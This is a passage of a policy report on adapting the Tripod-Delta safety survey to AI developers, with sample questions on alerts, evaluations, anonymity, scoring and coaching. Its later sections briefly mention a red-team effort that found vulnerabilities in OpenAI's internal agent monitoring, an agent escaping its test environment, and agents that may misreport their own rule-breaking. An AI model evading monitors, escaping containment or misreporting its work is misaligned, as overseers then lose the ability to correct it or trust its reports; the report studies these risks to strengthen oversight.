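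Published scorecards rely on less direct evidence. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has independent reviewers grade developers on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. A company's official answer about how it handles alerts may differ a lot from what an employee on call overnight would say.

None of these arrangements applies Tripod. Most would show whether a developer has a rule, a control or a safe model, but they are less suited to showing how often people have to work around the rule, which is what Tripod-Delta measures.

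### Adapting the failure types

Hudson's group began on the desert rigs by asking specialists where their own rig was weak. An examiner of an AI developer could do the same with the people who write training tasks, run evaluations, maintain test environments, answer alerts and decide on releases. Each group would describe recent problems under each of the eleven failure types, and the examiner would turn these accounts into questions.

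Most of the types can keep their names but need new content. Hardware would cover computing capacity and monitoring software. Maintenance management would include training tasks and tests that go out of date, and defences would include sealed test environments and the means to stop a run. Frequent false alarms belong under error-enforcing conditions if a manager chose the threshold that causes them, because people who have dismissed fifty false alarms are more likely to dismiss a real one. Tripod has no type for staffing, so the examiner should include several questions about understaffed teams under organisation.

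Questions about open internet connections and shared logins, written from the incidents of 2026, would have exposed the weaknesses of that July, but the next incident may involve neither. As a precaution, the examiner can set aside one case, such as the Medicare portal, write the questions from other material, and then check whether they would have produced adverse answers in that case. This test is weak because everyone involved now knows what happened, so the examiner should repeat it with each new incident.

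Anthropic has already surveyed 132 of its engineers and held 53 interviews about how AI affected their work, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work*. So engineers at an AI developer will answer a questionnaire, at least on a subject that doesn't threaten anyone.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic drew evidence about risk from a survey of how staff use its models. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Questions about specific events should reduce the problems of framing and calibration, though not of sample size, because it is easier to remember whether an alert had an owner than to estimate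 how much faster one works.

### Twelve sample questions

The questions in the table are illustrations, and nobody has tried them at a developer. They all concern the past six months, and the last column gives a record an examiner could use to check the answer.

| Type | Question | Adverse answer | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Have you cut short a safety test because there was not enough computing capacity? | Yes | Job queue |
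| Design | Have you started a run with the wrong settings because two options looked alike? | Yes | List of cancelled runs |
| Maintenance management | Has a training task stayed in use for more than a week after someone reported a fault in it? | Yes | Fault reports |
| Procedures | Have you followed written instructions for an alert and found that they described an older system? | Yes | Version history |
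| Error-enforcing conditions | Have you worked a full day after an alert woke you during the night? | Yes | Alert log and rota |
| Housekeeping | Has your team left an alarm switched off for more than a month after turning it off "temporarily"? | Yes | Alarm settings |
| Incompatible goals | Has a launch kept its date although a planned safety evaluation was unfinished? | Yes | Launch calendar and evaluation report |
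| Communication | Have you discovered by chance a problem in your own work that another team already knew about? | Yes | Dates of messages |
| Communication | Did you get an answer within a week to the last safety concern you raised? | No | Message or ticket |
| Organisation | Have you seen an alert that still had no named owner after 24 hours? | Yes | Alert log |
| Training | Did the last person to join your on-call rota handle a practice incident first? | No | Training record |
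| Defences | Has your team practised stopping a test while it was running? | No | Record of the drill |

Each question also needs the answer options "don't know" and "does not apply", since not everyone works on call or raises a safety concern in a given six months.

A launch that went ahead on schedule with an evaluation unfinished may still have been safe, for example if the evaluation concerned a feature that the company had removed. As with the crew that worked for 24 hours, one answer is only a sign, and the examiner would look for others of the same type. A company could easily game the question about owners by having its software automatically put a name on every alert. The answers would improve even if the people named never looked at the alerts. A second question about whether the owner had replied would make this trick less effective.

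The adverse answer is "yes" for nine of the twelve questions here and "no" for three, so a full set would need more questions about good practice to balance the effect of wording.

One or two questions per type are far too few for a score, but all 20 per type would be a lot to ask of busy engineers. The examiner could give each person five of the 20 questions for each type, chosen at random. At the pace of the hospital survey, those 55 questions would take 11 to 15 minutes. In a team of twelve, each question would get three answers on average, and colleagues couldn't easily agree on answers beforehand because they would see different questions.

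### Respondents and anonymity

The examiner should choose respondents by team, because people on different teams saw different causes of the 2026 incidents. People who write training tasks would know about faulty tasks, and people on call would know about alerts. Leaders should answer as a separate group. Suppose 14 of 20 people on call have seen an alert without an owner, but only one of the eight leaders above them has. Pooling their answers would give 54% and hide the more important finding, that the leaders don't know what happens to alerts.

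Illinois protects employees responsible for the risk of serious incidents, but that group is too narrow for a Tripod-Delta check because it probably leaves out the person who sets a launch date. A check should also include the staff of outside testing partners, since Anthropic's three July incidents took place in a partner's environment.

People will answer honestly only if they believe nobody can trace their answers. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and that OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, staff would find it hard after such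 dismissals to trust a survey they fill in on a company laptop through a company login. An outside body should run the survey on its own system and keep the individual answers.

Results can expose a few people's answers even when names are left out. Suppose the examiner reports that 9 of 30 people in a department answered "yes" to a question, and that 6 of the 26 in its largest team did. Anyone can work out that three of the other four said "yes". The examiner should therefore fix the groups in advance, report none with fewer than about ten people, and check that subtraction doesn't reveal the results of a smaller group. If three people maintain all the test environments, the examiner will have to learn about their problems from records or from the answers of the teams that use the environments.

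Under the contract terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Questions about checkable facts would make independent confirmation easier. If staff report alerts without owners, the assessor can count them in the log and publish that figure. A survey contract should still state that the examiner may publish group results.

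### From scores to someone who can act

The scoring can follow the original method, with one profile for each team. The examiner should report "don't know" answers separately and leave out any overall figure.

The head of a team can act on some results by rewriting instructions or arranging a drill. Other results concern decisions that no team controls. If evaluations are regularly unfinished at launch, the head of evaluation can ask for more people but probably can't move the date. Under the White House Accord, each company's board committee has to make sure that the company fixes the problems that auditors and evaluators find, so results like this should go to that committee. The committee would need a named person and a deadline for each fix, and the examiner should return to check whether it was made.

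The first page of the survey should say whom to call about an immediate danger, such as an agent that is outside its test environment right now, because it may be three weeks before anybody analyses the answers. The person who takes the call must have the authority to stop the run.

### Few developers and few accidents

Tripod-Delta's norms for communication came from more than 250 organisations, but only six companies signed the White House Accord. If developers' scores varied as much as those organisations' scores did, with a standard deviation of 18 points, an average based on six companies would be uncertain by about 19 points either way. A developer could hardly tell whether a score of 45% was good or bad for its industry.

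Some questions don't require a norm from other AI developers. A company can decide that every alert must have an owner within a day and treat each exception as a fault, whatever its competitors do. For other questions, the examiner could borrow norms from the larger software industry, where thousands of companies have on-call rotas and outdated instructions.

Developers could also agree on a common set of questions. The signatories of the accord have promised to meet to set standards, and California's SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. But six companies would still be a small group to compare, so each would do better to compare its own teams and its own results over time.

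Validation is harder because serious accidents are rare. The Illinois law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-ins of 2026 probably did not meet it. Smaller incidents are more common, as shown by the number of organisations that OpenAI had to notify, but a team that searches harder will find more of them.

A developer can plant harmless warnings and see what people do, which an oil company mostly can't. The examiner could send five realistic alarms to each of ten teams with bad profiles and ten with good ones, and record whether someone with authority responds within an hour. If this happens for 60% of the alarms sent to teams with good profiles and 30% of those sent to teams with bad ones, the test has roughly an 85% chance of detecting the difference, assuming responses within a team are independent. They won't be entirely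 independent, so more teams would be better. But too many planted alarms would teach people to ignore real ones.

METR (2026) describes a precedent for deliberately testing controls, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If teams with bad profiles also responded slowly to warnings, that would show that the answers reflect something about how a team behaves when it gets a warning, though it would not prove that the profile predicts disasters.

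### Small teams and coached answers

Many teams at a developer may have only about ten people. If answers varied as they did in the Dutch hospitals, ten respondents would give a score on procedures with a reliability of only 0.37. The examiner could combine answers from teams that depend on the same decision, such as all those that use one test environment. In a small team, it also makes sense to follow up individual answers. One person's report that an alarm has been off for two months is reason enough to check the settings, and if the report is right, the average of the other answers hardly matters.

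Coaching would be a greater threat. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters reporting, describes companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. A bad profile in a published audit could cost their shareholders far more than the Illinois law's maximum penalty of $3 million per violation. Nobody has proposed tying a licence to Tripod scores, but if a regulator did, managers would have a strong reason to coach their staff.

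The best protection is to keep the survey separate from the compliance audit. The public report could give the share of staff who answered, the repairs the company promised and how many it finished on time, while only the board committee and the examiner would see the scores. Outsiders would lose a simple but unreliable way to compare companies.

Checking answers against records also helps. If managers persuaded people to change 15% of their answers from adverse to favourable, and the records show what happened, checking 20 random answers would find at least one false answer 96% of the time. People also make honest mistakes, so the examiner should look at whether the errors favour the team. Coaching produces errors that make the team look better, whereas forgetting should also produce some that make it look worse.

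All this depends on an examiner who is free to displease the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which would pay it directly for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Illinois law bars any financial interest between auditor and developer, except a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

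Few specialists in industrial safety surveys have worked with AI developers, which would be a further obstacle. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators who are new to it. The specialists could work under an evaluator such as METR, which already has the right to publish.

### Work that staff do not see

Tripod-Delta relies on people who have seen what happens at work. On an oil platform, someone usually sees when a crew has to wait for a tool, but at an AI developer, agents may do thousands of runs overnight and the engineer responsible may see only a summary. In Anthropic's survey, engineers said they could fully hand over up to 20% of their work to its Claude model, and that share has probably grown since.

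An engineer who has seen only summaries of agent runs can honestly answer "no" to a question about misbehaviour or a missing safeguard, so the profile would look better as people monitored less. The check should therefore include questions about monitoring, such as whether the respondent has read the complete record of at least one agent run in the past month. A high share of "don't know" answers should also count as a finding.

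The examiner can answer other questions from the records. A random sample works well for common weaknesses. If 10% of runs had no monitoring, a sample of 300 would usually give an estimate between about 7% and 13%. A sample that size is nearly useless for rare events, since it has only a 3% chance of including something that happens once in 10,000 runs. Finding rare events requires software that searches every record, and people who test whether the software misses any.

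The examiner could also put the questions to the agents. An agent could review the record of its run and report that its instructions contradicted each other or that a tool was missing, and it might do this more thoroughly than a tired engineer. But an agent that has broken a rule may misreport it, and an agent reviewing the work of another copy of the same model may miss the same problems that the copy missed. The examiner could use the agents' answers to choose records for a person to read, but should not count those answers in the staff's scores.

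Some latent failures may also start with an agent, for example if it writes the instructions that other agents follow or decides which alerts a person sees. Staff would not remember making the bad decision, because the agent made it. The examiner should ask who let the agent make that kind of decision and who last checked the results. If nobody on the team can name such a person, the adverse answer belongs under organisation.
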